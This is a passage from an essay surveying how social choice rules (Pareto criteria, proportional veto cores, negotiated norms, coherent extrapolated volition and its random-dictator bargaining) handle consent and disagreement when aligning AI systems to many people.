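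This works well for coffee because each person can have a different cup. It helps less when the woman and her brother get different advice about the same car keys. The guarantee also covers only each group's average, so individual members can still lose. And it compares the model with the best fixed mix of answers for the group, not with what its members had before.

Other methods try to represent disagreement instead of averaging it. Halpern and colleagues describe sets of several reward models that together reproduce the split among raters. A developer can use these to show users several answers, or to vary the answer from one conversation to the next. In the example, the model might give X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent. That seems fairer to the smaller group than giving Y only 2 percent of the time, but a rater who thinks Y is dangerous has not agreed that the model should give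 it 40 percent of the time.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look at whether each individual gains or loses relative to a baseline model that chooses between two answers at random. They show that, if preferences are linear and users ask the same questions that raters saw, pooled RLHF has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random for each question and following her choice. In data on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, some people did worse than the baseline under RLHF, and some did worse under a model that maximised average welfare.

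Wojtowicz and colleagues then add a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. When the floor is set at the random-choice baseline, average welfare is lower than without a floor, because protecting a small number of people reduces the welfare of everyone else. But nobody does worse than under random choice, so if anybody gains, the model is a Pareto improvement over a random one. Hardly anyone's status quo is a random model, though, so a person could be above the floor and still be worse off than with last year's model, or with no model at all.

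### The criterion as a test for AI systems

Conitzer and colleagues state the Pareto criterion as one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, which requires the social preference to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. In this form, the criterion doesn't rule out any ranking of A and B if even one person disagrees or is indifferent. They don't offer it as a test of consent, although they expect that using social choice theory will lead to "broader buy-in". That is a prediction about how people will react, and we would have to ask them to find out if it is right.

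Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a whole AI system as a voting rule that takes a request and its stakeholders' stated preferences and produces an output. They call the system Pareto efficient if its outputs meet the Pareto criterion for those preferences, and note that this has nothing to do with fairness.

One of their examples is a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree. Its stakeholders are the education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions that each want a prominent place in the answers. A chatbot that always gave the answer one university wanted most would be Pareto efficient, whatever the other stakeholders thought.

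Nobody can check every possible output, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing what the system produces with and without the stakeholders' preferences. If the output without those preferences is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, the consultation has made things worse. This test is useful for finding faults, but a system passes if even one stakeholder prefers the new output and all the others prefer the old one, so passing shows only that the stakeholders don't all favour going back.

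Bachmann and colleagues address consent more directly when they discuss whether to deploy a system at all. Stakeholders might consent to software that filters job applications only if its bias is below a certain level, and they may disagree about the level. One proposal is a median-based procedure, which limits the influence of extreme or strategic answers. Suppose five stakeholders would accept a gap between men's and women's error rates of at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 percentage points. The median is 3, so a system with a gap of 3 could be deployed, although two of the five have not consented to it.

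### Acting only on what society agrees about

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) define social alignment in terms of agreement. Because people disagree, society has no complete ranking of its options, only a partial ranking made up of the comparisons on which people generally agree. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices never contradict this partial ranking.

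For Ann and Ben, respecting this ranking means choosing one of the Pareto optimal options, which are A, B, C and E. Because they disagree about S and E, the system may even move them from S to E, although Ben opposes the move.

Korinek and Balwit accept that the partial ranking leaves many choices open. Society may agree to let operators decide some of them, as it lets companies compete even though one company's gain is often another's loss. Other choices will be contentious whatever the system does, and Korinek and Balwit regard resolving those conflicts as a task for governance. They describe rights as a common way to protect what people agree on while leaving the rest open. If Ann and Ben agreed that each had a right to at least what S gives them, the system could no longer choose E.

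Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement to get more guidance from the ranking. Society generally agrees, for example, that it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate against minorities, even if a few people think otherwise. But 99 percent agreement in a country of 50 million leaves 500,000 people who disagree. It may well be right to overrule them when they want to discriminate, but the reason is that discrimination is wrong, not that they consented. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a ranking for all of humanity would leave more choices undecided than a ranking for one town.

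Their definition of an externality raises a further problem. They say an AI system imposes one when it affects people without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. By that definition, a company that watches people without asking imposes no externality if it then pays them enough to make up for it. But those people, like Coleman's pedestrian, never agreed to what they were compensated for.

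## Aggregation rules that let people withhold consent

A ranking of options doesn't show which ones a person would refuse. Ben ranks A above S whether he would be content with A or insulted by it, so a rule that uses only his ranking treats the two cases alike. Under some recent rules, people therefore report which options they would accept as well as which they prefer. These rules build on the older idea of giving every group of voters a limited veto.

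### A veto in proportion to numbers

Suppose 60 people rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and 40 people rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote picks *a*, which 40 people like least. "Computing the proportional veto core" (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses this example to argue that the right choice depends on what the group is deciding. If the options are presidents, *b* would face constant opposition from 60 percent of the public. If the options are terms for ending an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the fighting.

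In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure to protect people in the minority. Each voter proposes one option, and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking off the option they like least until one is left. Nobody gets their worst option, but the order of turns can decide the result. Suppose Ann proposes A, Ben proposes B, and both like the status quo least. Whoever goes first strikes off the status quo, and whoever goes second strikes off the other person's proposal, leaving their own.

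Hervé Moulin removed the turns in 1981 by giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. Let n be the number of voters and m the number of options. A group T blocks an option x if there is a set of options, Y, that everyone in T prefers to x, and

|Y|/m > 1 − |T|/n

where |Y| and |T| are the numbers of options and people in each. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. In the example, the 40 people prefer two thirds of the options to a. That is more than 60 percent, so they can block a. Everyone prefers b to c, which is enough to block c. The other 60 people prefer only a to b, and one third is less than 40 percent, so b survives. If the minority had only 30 people, they could no longer block a, and the majority could block b.

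Moulin proved that at least one option always survives the vetoes, and that no rule can give groups of every size a larger veto without sometimes leaving no option. But the surviving option may be unacceptable to everyone. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, give an example with three voters and options a, b, c and d. Each voter approves a different pair from b, c and d, ranks option a third, and ranks the remaining option last. Each can veto one option and vetoes the one ranked last, which leaves only option a. All three voters would have refused it, but their rankings don't record which options they find acceptable.

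### Asking for consent separately

*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each voter reports an acceptance threshold as well as a utility for every option. Voters approve the options whose utility reaches their threshold. A rule then gives "societal consent" to none, some or all of the options, and somebody chooses among the accepted ones later.

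If Ann and Ben both set their thresholds at 5, Ann approves A, C and E, and Ben approves B and C. Neither approves S, even though it is the status quo.

Dong and colleagues give grounds for blocking an option when too few people approve it, when it disproportionately burdens a minority, or when a clearly better option exists.

The simplest way to apply the first ground is to accept every option that at least a fraction α of voters approve. If α is 1, only C passes. If α is one half, A, B, C and E all pass, and E would leave Ben with less than he has at S. Dong and colleagues prove that these threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions. The verdict on an option must not depend on what people think of the others. The rule must treat all voters alike, and it must treat two options alike if every voter is indifferent between them. An option that passes must still pass if another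 voter approves it.

Such a rule treats disapproval by 30 percent of voters the same whether they are scattered people who mildly dislike an option for different reasons or a close-knit community that ranks it near the bottom. To protect the community, Dong and colleagues define the Disapproval Veto Core, which adds to Moulin's core the condition that a group can block an option only if all its members disapprove of it. This prevents voters from helping to block an option they have said they would accept.

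Their case for this rule begins with the requirement that we should be able to identify a group responsible for each option's exclusion. A united minority facing a majority with exactly opposite preferences should be able to exclude its worst options in proportion to its size. Whether a group can block an option should depend only on what its own members report. A group that can block an option should also keep that power if a member comes to rank more options above that option, or to approve more of the other options. Any rule that meets these conditions excludes every option that the Disapproval Veto Core excludes.

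### How Ben runs out of veto

With two voters and six options, one person can block an option they disapprove of only if they prefer at least four options (more than half) to it. Ann and Ben together can block an option if both disapprove of it and both prefer some other option.

Ann and Ben can each block S alone. Together they can block D, because both prefer C to it. Ann can block B because she prefers four options to it, and Ben can block E because he prefers five options to it. Nobody can block C, because both approve of it. Ben disapproves of A, but he prefers only three options to it (B, C and D), which is exactly half, so he cannot block it. The Disapproval Veto Core therefore contains A and C.

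Dong and colleagues also describe the rule as a game in which voters spend budgets to remove options. With n voters, each voter's budget is just under 1/n of the amount needed to remove every option. The rule excludes an option if, whenever voters' spending leaves it in place, some group that disapproves of the option could spend differently and guarantee each member a better worst remaining option, whatever the other voters do.

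In the example, Ben's budget covers just under three options. To guarantee something better than A, he has to remove A, S and E, so he falls just short. If E is taken off the list, each person's budget covers just under two and a half options, and Ben needs to remove only A and S. He can then block A, and only C remains.

Neither A nor Ben's opinion of it has changed. E was never going to pass, but while it was on the list, Ben needed part of his veto to guard against it. Someone who wanted A to pass could add E so that Ben would have less of his veto left to use against A.

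A proportional veto is therefore much weaker than a right to individual consent. If everyone must approve, each person can exclude every option and so has a veto power of 100 percent, compared with 1/n under the Disapproval Veto Core in a group of n people. In a town of 10,000 choosing from 500 options, a resident can't be sure of excluding any of them, however strongly she objects, unless at least 20 other people dislike the same options.

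The dependence on the list matters especially when an AI system writes the options. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) apply Moulin's idea to the Habermas machine, a system that drafts statements for a divided group to agree on. They measure a group's veto as a share of what the language model tends to write instead of a share of a fixed list. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and insults a minority the other 1 percent. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the Habermas machine's voting rule would pick the insult whenever a slight majority preferred it. With a proportional veto, even a small minority could block it. But if the model mostly wrote insults, the minority would need a much larger veto to block them all. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly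 acceptable to the voters. In their experiments, they asked a model to write from the viewpoints of randomly drawn voters.

### Combining the three grounds

The Disapproval Veto Core can accept options with very little support. If Ann and Ben raise their thresholds to 7, neither approves C, but C still passes because there is no option they both prefer to it.

One remedy is to double everyone's veto. A majority could then block anything it disapproved of, but small groups would also have twice the power. Dong and colleagues prefer the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a group T that disapproves of an option x can block it if

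|T|/s(x) > 1 − |Y|/m

where s(x) is the number of people who approve x, and Y is again a set of options that everyone in T prefers to x. An option that nobody approves is blocked automatically.

Suppose 10 of 100 voters disapprove of an option and the other 90 approve. The 10 can block it if they prefer more than 89 percent of the options to it, compared with 90 percent under the Disapproval Veto Core. If 40 disapprove and 60 approve, the 40 need to prefer only a third of the options to it, compared with 60 percent under the Disapproval Veto Core. More than half of the voters can always block an option they disapprove of. Small minorities therefore get little more than a proportional veto, but a group's power to block grows quickly as it approaches half of the voters.

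| Rule | Thresholds of 5 | Thresholds of 5, without E | Thresholds of 7 | Thresholds of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves | C | C | None | C, D |
| At least half approve | A, B, C, E | A, B, C | A, B, E | A, B, C, D, E |
| Disapproval Veto Core | A, C | C | A, C | A, C, D |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | C | C | None | C, D |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core matches unanimous approval here only because there are two voters, so that one objector is already half the electorate.

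When both thresholds are 4, D passes under every rule in the table, even though C is a Pareto improvement over it. People can consent to one option while preferring another, so a rule based on what they consent to need not satisfy the Pareto criterion. Whoever makes the final choice would have to apply that criterion.

The third ground partly achieves this. Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. A voter counts in favour of x over y if she approves x and disapproves of y, or if she disapproves of both and prefers x. The disapproval Smith set consists of the options that can reach every other option through a chain in which each option beats or ties the next. If there is an option that everyone approves, the set contains only such options. Applying it after the Approval-Weighted Veto Core covers all three grounds. The combination still doesn't remove D when both thresholds are 4, because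 everyone then approves both C and D, and the method treats them as equals.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied these rules to:

- 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people ranked and could flag as unacceptable;
- 600 artificial elections;
- nine surveys from political elections;
- 60 elections among 100 imaginary kidney patients, based on how 301 people weighed features such patients might have;
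- 60 elections among policies for self-driving cars, with 137 countries as the voters, based on choices people made in the Moral Machine experiment.

The Disapproval Veto Core accepted at least one option that fewer than half of voters approved in 52 of the 319 sets of AI answers, and in every political, kidney and self-driving car election. In the typical political election, 4 percent of voters approved the least popular option it accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never accepted an option that most voters disapproved of, as the theory guarantees.

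A simple majority threshold had the opposite weakness. In 50 of the 319 sets of AI answers and 37 of the 60 kidney elections, it accepted an option that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. This never happened in the political or self-driving car elections, so minorities need the extra protection much more in some settings than in others.

In 175 of the sets of AI answers, at least one answer had everyone's approval. In at least 132 of these sets, the majority threshold and both veto cores each also accepted an answer that some people did not approve. The disapproval Smith set accepted only unanimously approved answers in all 175.

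These tests show how the rules behave, but they involve less actual consent than the name suggests. For the kidney and self-driving car elections, Dong and colleagues used a model of each voter's preferences to calculate which options that voter would approve. In the AI data, they counted an answer as approved unless the person had flagged it. Flagging was optional, so someone who skipped it for that reason would count as consenting to everything.

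### Negotiated norms

Even a rule that gives weight to refusals starts with a list of options and each person's judgment of them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would rather have the people concerned negotiate the standards that an AI system must meet. They doubt anyone can put the preferences of all humanity on a common scale, and they think no company or government that could realistically build an AI to serve everyone impartially would have an incentive to build one. They propose instead that many systems should each follow norms suited to their role. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming other people.

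Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of how this differs from counting preferences. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. A model trained on the average answer would write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, and they defend this with Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection. They add that everyone might prefer such a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

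The proposal has an advantage over a single ranking of outcomes, because people with very different values can agree that an assistant shouldn't help with fraud without agreeing on how bad fraud is compared with boredom. But they may find more than one norm acceptable. Suppose writers and readers are discussing whether a model may imitate living authors. The norm could allow this only with permission, for a fee, or freely for private use. Both sides may prefer any of these norms to having none, since without one, lawsuits would shut the service down. Writers would still hold out for the first and readers for the third, just as Ann holds out for A and Ben for B.

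Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two accounts of a fair agreement. The first requires that everyone gain compared with a fair starting position, and perhaps also requires some symmetry. The second, which they favour, requires that the norm be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. They don't develop either account far enough to choose among the three norms.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares some of their authors, suggests treating the Nash bargaining solution as the ideal agreement, with gains measured from what people would get without cooperating. Starting from S, this solution selects C. It also gives more to whoever has the better fallback. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, manipulation or deception, but a publisher whose fallback is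 better because it can afford a long lawsuit isn't necessarily coercing anyone.

Because real negotiations are slow, Levine and colleagues would have an AI system choose between quicker substitutes, such as following a rule or simulating the bargain. It would pick the method with the highest expected product of the parties' gains, minus a penalty for the resources the method uses. Unlike Nash's solution, this choice depends on the scale of each person's utilities. Doubling all of Ann's utilities doubles the product but leaves the penalty the same, so the system may switch to a method that uses more resources. A simulated bargain also produces only hypothetical consent, though Levine and colleagues consider actual bargaining crucial in new situations with many parties.

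Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that negotiations may fail. If an AI system hardly affects anyone else, they see little harm in letting each party run its own system. They worry more about systems that place large burdens on others, and hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. Such agreement seems plausible for standards everyone needs, but less so when one side benefits from having no standard.

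### What a right to refuse costs

If Ann and Ben both set their thresholds at 7, no option is approved by both, so they stay at S, even though neither of them approves it. This kind of deadlock is the usual objection to Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule. A proportional veto avoids it, but only by letting an option pass when someone refuses it.

Some deadlocks arise because people can express a doubt on the ballot only by vetoing. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) considers three people deciding on a reform. Each has private evidence about the reform's merits, and that evidence is right two times in three. If they all want the same thing, they should adopt the reform when at least two of them have favourable evidence. Under unanimity, someone with unfavourable evidence hesitates to block the reform, because her vote matters only if the other two consent,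 which suggests that their evidence is favourable. The group makes the right decision about 88 percent of the time.

Under the rule proposed by Bouton and colleagues, people can consent, dissent or veto, and the reform passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it. People with doubts can then dissent without stopping the reform, and in this example the group always makes the right decision. Someone who would lose from the reform can still veto it, but the rule does not stop others from vetoing it just to get better terms.

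People can use the same tactics with thresholds by exaggerating them. Suppose Ann would accept anything worth at least 5 to her, Ben would accept anything worth at least 3 to him, and a rule requires both to approve. If both are honest, A and C pass. If only Ben exaggerates, claiming a threshold of 5, only C passes. If only Ann exaggerates, claiming a threshold of 7, only A passes. If both make these claims, nothing passes.

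Dong and colleagues assume that people tell the truth, and leave incentives to later work. A smaller veto reduces what someone can achieve by reporting a false threshold. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, Ben couldn't exclude A just by claiming a threshold of 5. But he could still block A by falsely ranking it last, and he wouldn't need to worry about S because Ann would block it anyway.

One possible remedy is to reward people for accepting more options. Halpern and colleagues describe a voting rule for approval ballots that protects flexible voters, who approve a large share of the options. For example, if more than 60 percent of voters each approve at least 40 percent of the options, the rule must choose a winner that at least one of those voters approves. This gives people a reason to approve more than their favourite, but they could also earn the protection by approving options they know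 will lose.

Buchanan's critics pointed out that a right to refuse can also protect an unjust status quo. If Ann and Ben are already at E, where she has 11 and he has 1, she can keep them there by refusing anything below 10. Chen and Ordeshook (1998) note that federalism and two-chamber parliaments also protect minorities by making the status quo harder to change, though they don't give everyone a veto. The minority they protect may be one that benefits from an injustice.

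A defender of veto rules can reply that keeping things as they are should need consent too. Dong and colleagues' rules allow for this, because the status quo can be one of the options. If Ben's threshold is 5, he can block E, and the Disapproval Veto Core contains A and C. Ann disapproves of both, so the rule ends the injustice by overriding her refusal. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core accepts no option, not even E. Ann and Ben would still have to live under one of the options, even though none has societal consent.

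All these rules also need a list of voters. *Voting and vetoing* models bargaining in committees where only some members hold a veto, and finds that the members without one get none of the gains. That is a strong reason to include everyone a decision affects. But under a proportional veto, each new voter reduces everybody else's share of the blocking power. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, four people choose among five options, and each person can block one option alone. The fourth person blocks b, which he likes least. When a fifth person joins, nobody can block anything alone, and b returns to the core, although the newcomer ranks it fourth out of five.

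One answer is to give more weight to the people with the most at stake. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) mentions a general version of the veto core in which voters can have unequal weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest letting the people whom an AI system could harm most judge what counts as harmful. Extra weight would help a village whose only well is next to a proposed mine. But the mine's future workers may say they have as much at stake, and the two groups can't settle that by a vote until somebody decides how much each vote counts.

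## Requiring an AI that acts for everyone to leave nobody worse off

Deciding how much each vote counts is hardest when the voters are everyone alive and the question is what a very powerful AI should do. Eight billion people can't negotiate with each other, so the best-known proposal relies on working out what they would want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the details. The AI would do what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. For example, it might stop anyone from turning people into paperclips but let people choose their own pizza toppings.

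Acting on what someone would agree to can be ordinary helpfulness when only one person is involved. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew there was no orange juice. Your evidence is what you know about him, as with the unconscious patient who would agree to a transfusion.

Arbital also presents extrapolated volition as a method that people could agree on in advance. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to settle it by experiment. Similarly, people with different values might accept an AI that works out what everyone would want on reflection, especially while nobody knows the answer. That would be actual consent, at least from people who couldn't guess that the answer would go against them, as Craswell's owners of risky land could.

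### A parliament of delegates

People would probably still disagree about some things after all this reflection, and a simple majority vote would ignore how much they care. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post (Cederborg, 2025), gives an extreme example. Suppose 51 percent of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would then hurt the 49 percent as much as it could. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would back down rather than risk a civil war, but with a powerful AI on its side it would face no such risk.

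The parliamentary version of extrapolated volition avoids this. Each person has a delegate who represents what she would want on reflection, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. They bargain as if, without a deal, the AI would pick one delegate at random and do whatever that delegate wanted. The AI never holds this draw, but it serves as the disagreement point, usually called the random-dictator baseline.

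This gives the 51 percent a reason to compromise, because there is a 49 percent chance that someone from the minority would decide alone. Small groups can also get their way on what matters most to them. In Arbital's example, few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group of animal rights activists who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

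### Who gains from a random dictator

If strong feelings give a group influence, they do so even when the group wants to cause harm. Thomas Cederborg, who analyses proposed goals for AI, pointed this out in forum posts. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note about it to the Arbital page in 2023.

In the note's example, 1 percent of people would create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. They aren't making a threat to get better terms. They really want this. Let an ordinary person's utility be 1 in Heaven, 0 if she gets nothing and −100 in Hell. If the other 99 percent would all choose Heaven for everyone, the random draw is worth

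0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to her. She would therefore rather have nothing for certain than face the draw. The 1 percent can demand the whole future for themselves in return for giving up Hell. If they prefer that to the draw, the deal is a Pareto improvement over the disagreement point.

In general, if a share p of people would choose Hell, and Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the draw is worth (1 − p) − ph to everyone else, counting Heaven as 1. If p is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and h is 100, the draw is worth about 0.9, so ordinary people would give up at most about a tenth of Heaven's value. The worse the harm a group wants to inflict, the more everyone else will concede to avoid it. If p is 1 percent and h is 10,000, the draw is worth about −99, and ordinary people would accept a certain outcome almost as bad as the Hell in Yudkowsky's example.

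These figures show the most that the 1 percent could demand. What they would get depends on how the delegates divide the gains, and some bargaining rules would leave the other 99 percent with much more. But ordinary people would still start from a position worse than nothing. The 1 percent weaken everyone else's position just by having their preferences, whereas Ann had to threaten to burn down the barn to weaken Ben's.

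The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates representing theories instead of people. Cederborg and Chi (2024) observe in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the flaw went unnoticed for years after Yudkowsky adapted the idea. The flaw hardly matters in Bostrom's setting, because a person seldom takes seriously a moral theory that demands harm to other theories. It matters when the delegates represent billions of people, because some of those people will want to harm others.

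### Allowing only improvements

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, described a plan to contain a powerful AI and use it for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He argued that any use of AI to make the world safe from dangerous AI should be "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both as judged by the citizens themselves and in terms of their well-being. He suggested choosing a plan by the Nash bargaining solution, with the random dictator as the disagreement point.

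In the comments, Cederborg objected that this would let a few fanatics dominate the result. Davidad replied that the random dictator would dictate only "which Pareto improvement is chosen", with a world with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. The dictator can't choose to hurt heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

The proposal therefore uses two baselines. The world without the AI determines which options are allowed, and the random draw determines where the bargaining over those options starts. In Yudkowsky's example, suppose an ordinary person would get 0 without the AI. If one of the 1 percent wins the draw, the worst he can now do is leave her there. The draw is worth

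0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

to her, so she would give up at most a hundredth of Heaven's value to avoid it. The 1 percent can no longer extract more than their share of the population would suggest. This is a great improvement over the original version, provided that at least one option is allowed.

### Can anything pass?

Cederborg's reply to Davidad argues that no option would meet this requirement. Suppose Gregg believes that Dave is a heretic, and that any AI powerful enough to punish heretics has a duty to do so. Gregg regards an AI that spares Dave as unethical, and would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the world's fate, no matter what he was offered. Dave doesn't want to suffer, so an AI that punishes him leaves him worse off than having no AI, while one that spares him leaves Gregg worse off by Gregg's own standards. So no powerful AI is a Pareto improvement over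 a world without one, even if it would cure everyone else's diseases.

Gregg's view is strange, but Cederborg builds it from common attitudes. Many people think that some failures of duty make a person unethical no matter what else they do, and many care about who is in charge. The argument works if even one person holds Gregg's view, and if one person in a billion held it, about eight people would.

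Cederborg concludes that the proposal is incoherent, because the delegates have nothing to vote on. It seems more accurate to say that the rule is clear but never allows anyone to build the AI. This gives Gregg a veto over everyone else's gains, and it may not even protect what people have now, because a less careful group might build an AI instead.

**Can the AI compensate Gregg?** A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post gave an example with nine heretics, one fanatic and a button that can make twenty cakes. Everyone wants cake, but the fanatic minds each cake a heretic gets as much as losing one of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, his utility rises by 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic's rises by 1. This is a Pareto improvement, but an unfair one. Giving everyone two cakes would leave the fanatic 16 worse off, so his ill will gets him more than half the cakes.

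Some number of cakes is always enough to satisfy a fanatic like this, since he would accept all twenty and the heretics would be no worse off. Cederborg answered that no number would satisfy Gregg. But the argument can also work with people whom enough cakes would satisfy, if there are two of them. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each regard the other as a heretic and mind each cake the other gets as much as losing m of their own. If Gregg gets g cakes and Jeff gets j, their gains are g − mj and j − mg, which add up to (1 − m)(g + j). When m is less than 1, an equal split benefits both. When m is more than 1, the total is negative, so at least one of them loses, however many cakes they share.

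It isn't clear how common such strong ill will is. The same commenter cited a survey in which over 20 percent of people agreed they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two. That requires an m of only one half, so two such people could still share a cake.

**Would Gregg change his mind?** The AI is supposed to follow people's extrapolated wishes, not their present ones. The commenter doubted that Gregg would still want to punish heretics after extrapolation. Heresy might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe, and fanatics already trade with people they regard as heretics without first demanding that they be punished. Cederborg agreed that many people would change their minds. But for some people, the wish to punish may be a basic value rather than a conclusion from mistaken beliefs, so learning more facts might not change it.

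For this reply to succeed, reflection would have to remove every value like Gregg's from a population of billions. The AI's designers could ensure this by choosing a method of extrapolation that always removes such values. But then the lack of objections wouldn't be evidence that people agreed, because the designers would have removed the objections themselves.

The commenter also suggested avoiding Gregg's objection by not letting any AI decide the world's fate. The delegates could create many AIs of roughly human ability that each improve the world a little, or an AI that has no duty to punish Dave because it can't. Cederborg replied that Gregg could regard creating these AIs as deciding the world's fate, and creating one that can't punish as shirking the duty.

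Davidad's own plan is more modest, and Gregg may not think an AI that only supplies clean water is in charge of anything. This reply could work if nobody objects to the AI's tasks, but it fails if Gregg and Jeff each think it wrong for heretics to have clean water and at least one of them regards any given person as a heretic.

The commenter eventually accepted Cederborg's argument for a baseline without AI and suggested other baselines. One was a world in which the AI already exists but does nothing, so that Gregg can't object to its existence. Cederborg answered that someone like Gregg might accept an idle AI, because it decides nothing, but still object once it acted. The commenter also suggested ignoring any preference that others be less happy.

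Cederborg answered this with an example from ancient Egypt, where builders sometimes reused an old temple's stones in a new one. Suppose two people each believe that the AI has a duty to rebuild a particular temple, but they have different temples in mind, and both temples would need the same stones. Neither person wishes anyone harm, and most people would be happy with either temple. But if each of the two would rather have no AI than one that failed in this duty, no AI can satisfy both.

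These versions of the argument all count every preference a person has. If "worse off" refers only to a person's own well-being, as in the second of Davidad's two standards, then giving Dave clean water doesn't make Gregg worse off. The set of allowed options is then much less likely to be empty. Cederborg notes that economists do something similar without saying so. An economist who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement doesn't check whether anyone objects to it because it will make life easier for heretics.

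Ignoring Gregg's objection seems right, because he has no claim to Dave's punishment. But the designers of an AI that ignored his objection couldn't say that everyone preferred it to having no AI.

### When there is much more to share

The engineer Eric Drexler was more hopeful in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that if AI greatly increases the world's resources, many more outcomes will leave every group better off than it is now, and groups will have less reason to fight over their shares.

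Suppose two groups have one unit of resources each, and every tenfold increase in a group's resources is worth the same to it. Each group can accept half of the new total or try to take everything. If it tries to take everything and fails, it keeps only the one unit it has now.

| Growth in total resources | Smallest share that leaves a group no worse off | Chance of success that makes fighting worthwhile |
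|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | Above 37% |
| 10 times | 5% | Above 77% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% | Above 91% |

A group can gain a lot by taking the other group's share when resources grow by half. But if resources grow a thousandfold, half the total is already worth 91 percent as much to a group as all of it, so the group has little reason to risk losing everything to get the rest.

This depends on people mainly wanting things that more resources can buy, and on each extra unit mattering less to them. More resources don't resolve Gregg's objection or provide a second set of the original temple stones. They also don't help two people who each mind the other's gains more than they value their own. But Drexler sought outcomes that were broadly acceptable, and a few people like Gregg don't make those impossible. The argument gives most groups a good reason to cooperate, which may matter more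 in practice than whether everyone gains.

Larger gains also widen the range of splits that leave nobody worse off. After thousandfold growth, one group could get 99.95 percent of the resources and the other 0.05 percent, and neither would be worse off than before. Davidad's random draw narrows that range. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and whichever wins the draw leaves the other with its original one unit. Both groups would then prefer an equal split to the draw, but they would also prefer any other split that gives each at least about 2 percent. The Nash solution is the equal split, but the groups would first have to agree to use the Nash solution.

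Ill will can still be an advantage in this larger set, as it was for the fanatic with the cakes. If most groups would be content with any share above 2 percent, and one would rather have no AI than see its neighbours do well, that group can insist on more. Not counting such people doesn't necessarily make everyone else safe. Cederborg gives the example of a rule that counts only an altruist, who wants the average life to improve, and a man who wants half of humanity punished. The AI could satisfy both by making half the population very happy and the other half miserable.

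### A say over what the AI wants for you

Cederborg thinks that choosing a different baseline would not fix the underlying problem. A very clever AI could find ways around many constraints, so an ordinary person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, should worry most about the AI's goals for him. Under extrapolated volition, billions of other people decide those goals, and Steve has almost no influence over them.

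Cederborg therefore proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. In one version, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if that preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. Under this rule, no delegate could choose Hell for people who objected, so nobody would have to make concessions to prevent it. Cederborg considers such influence necessary for a safe AI but far from sufficient.

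The proposal rules out any AI that simply does what a group wants, as another of Cederborg's examples shows. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, they all feel equally strongly, and nobody values autonomy for its own sake. The AI could change him without side effects. It would do so if it did what the group wants, but not if it gave Dave a say over preferences about himself.

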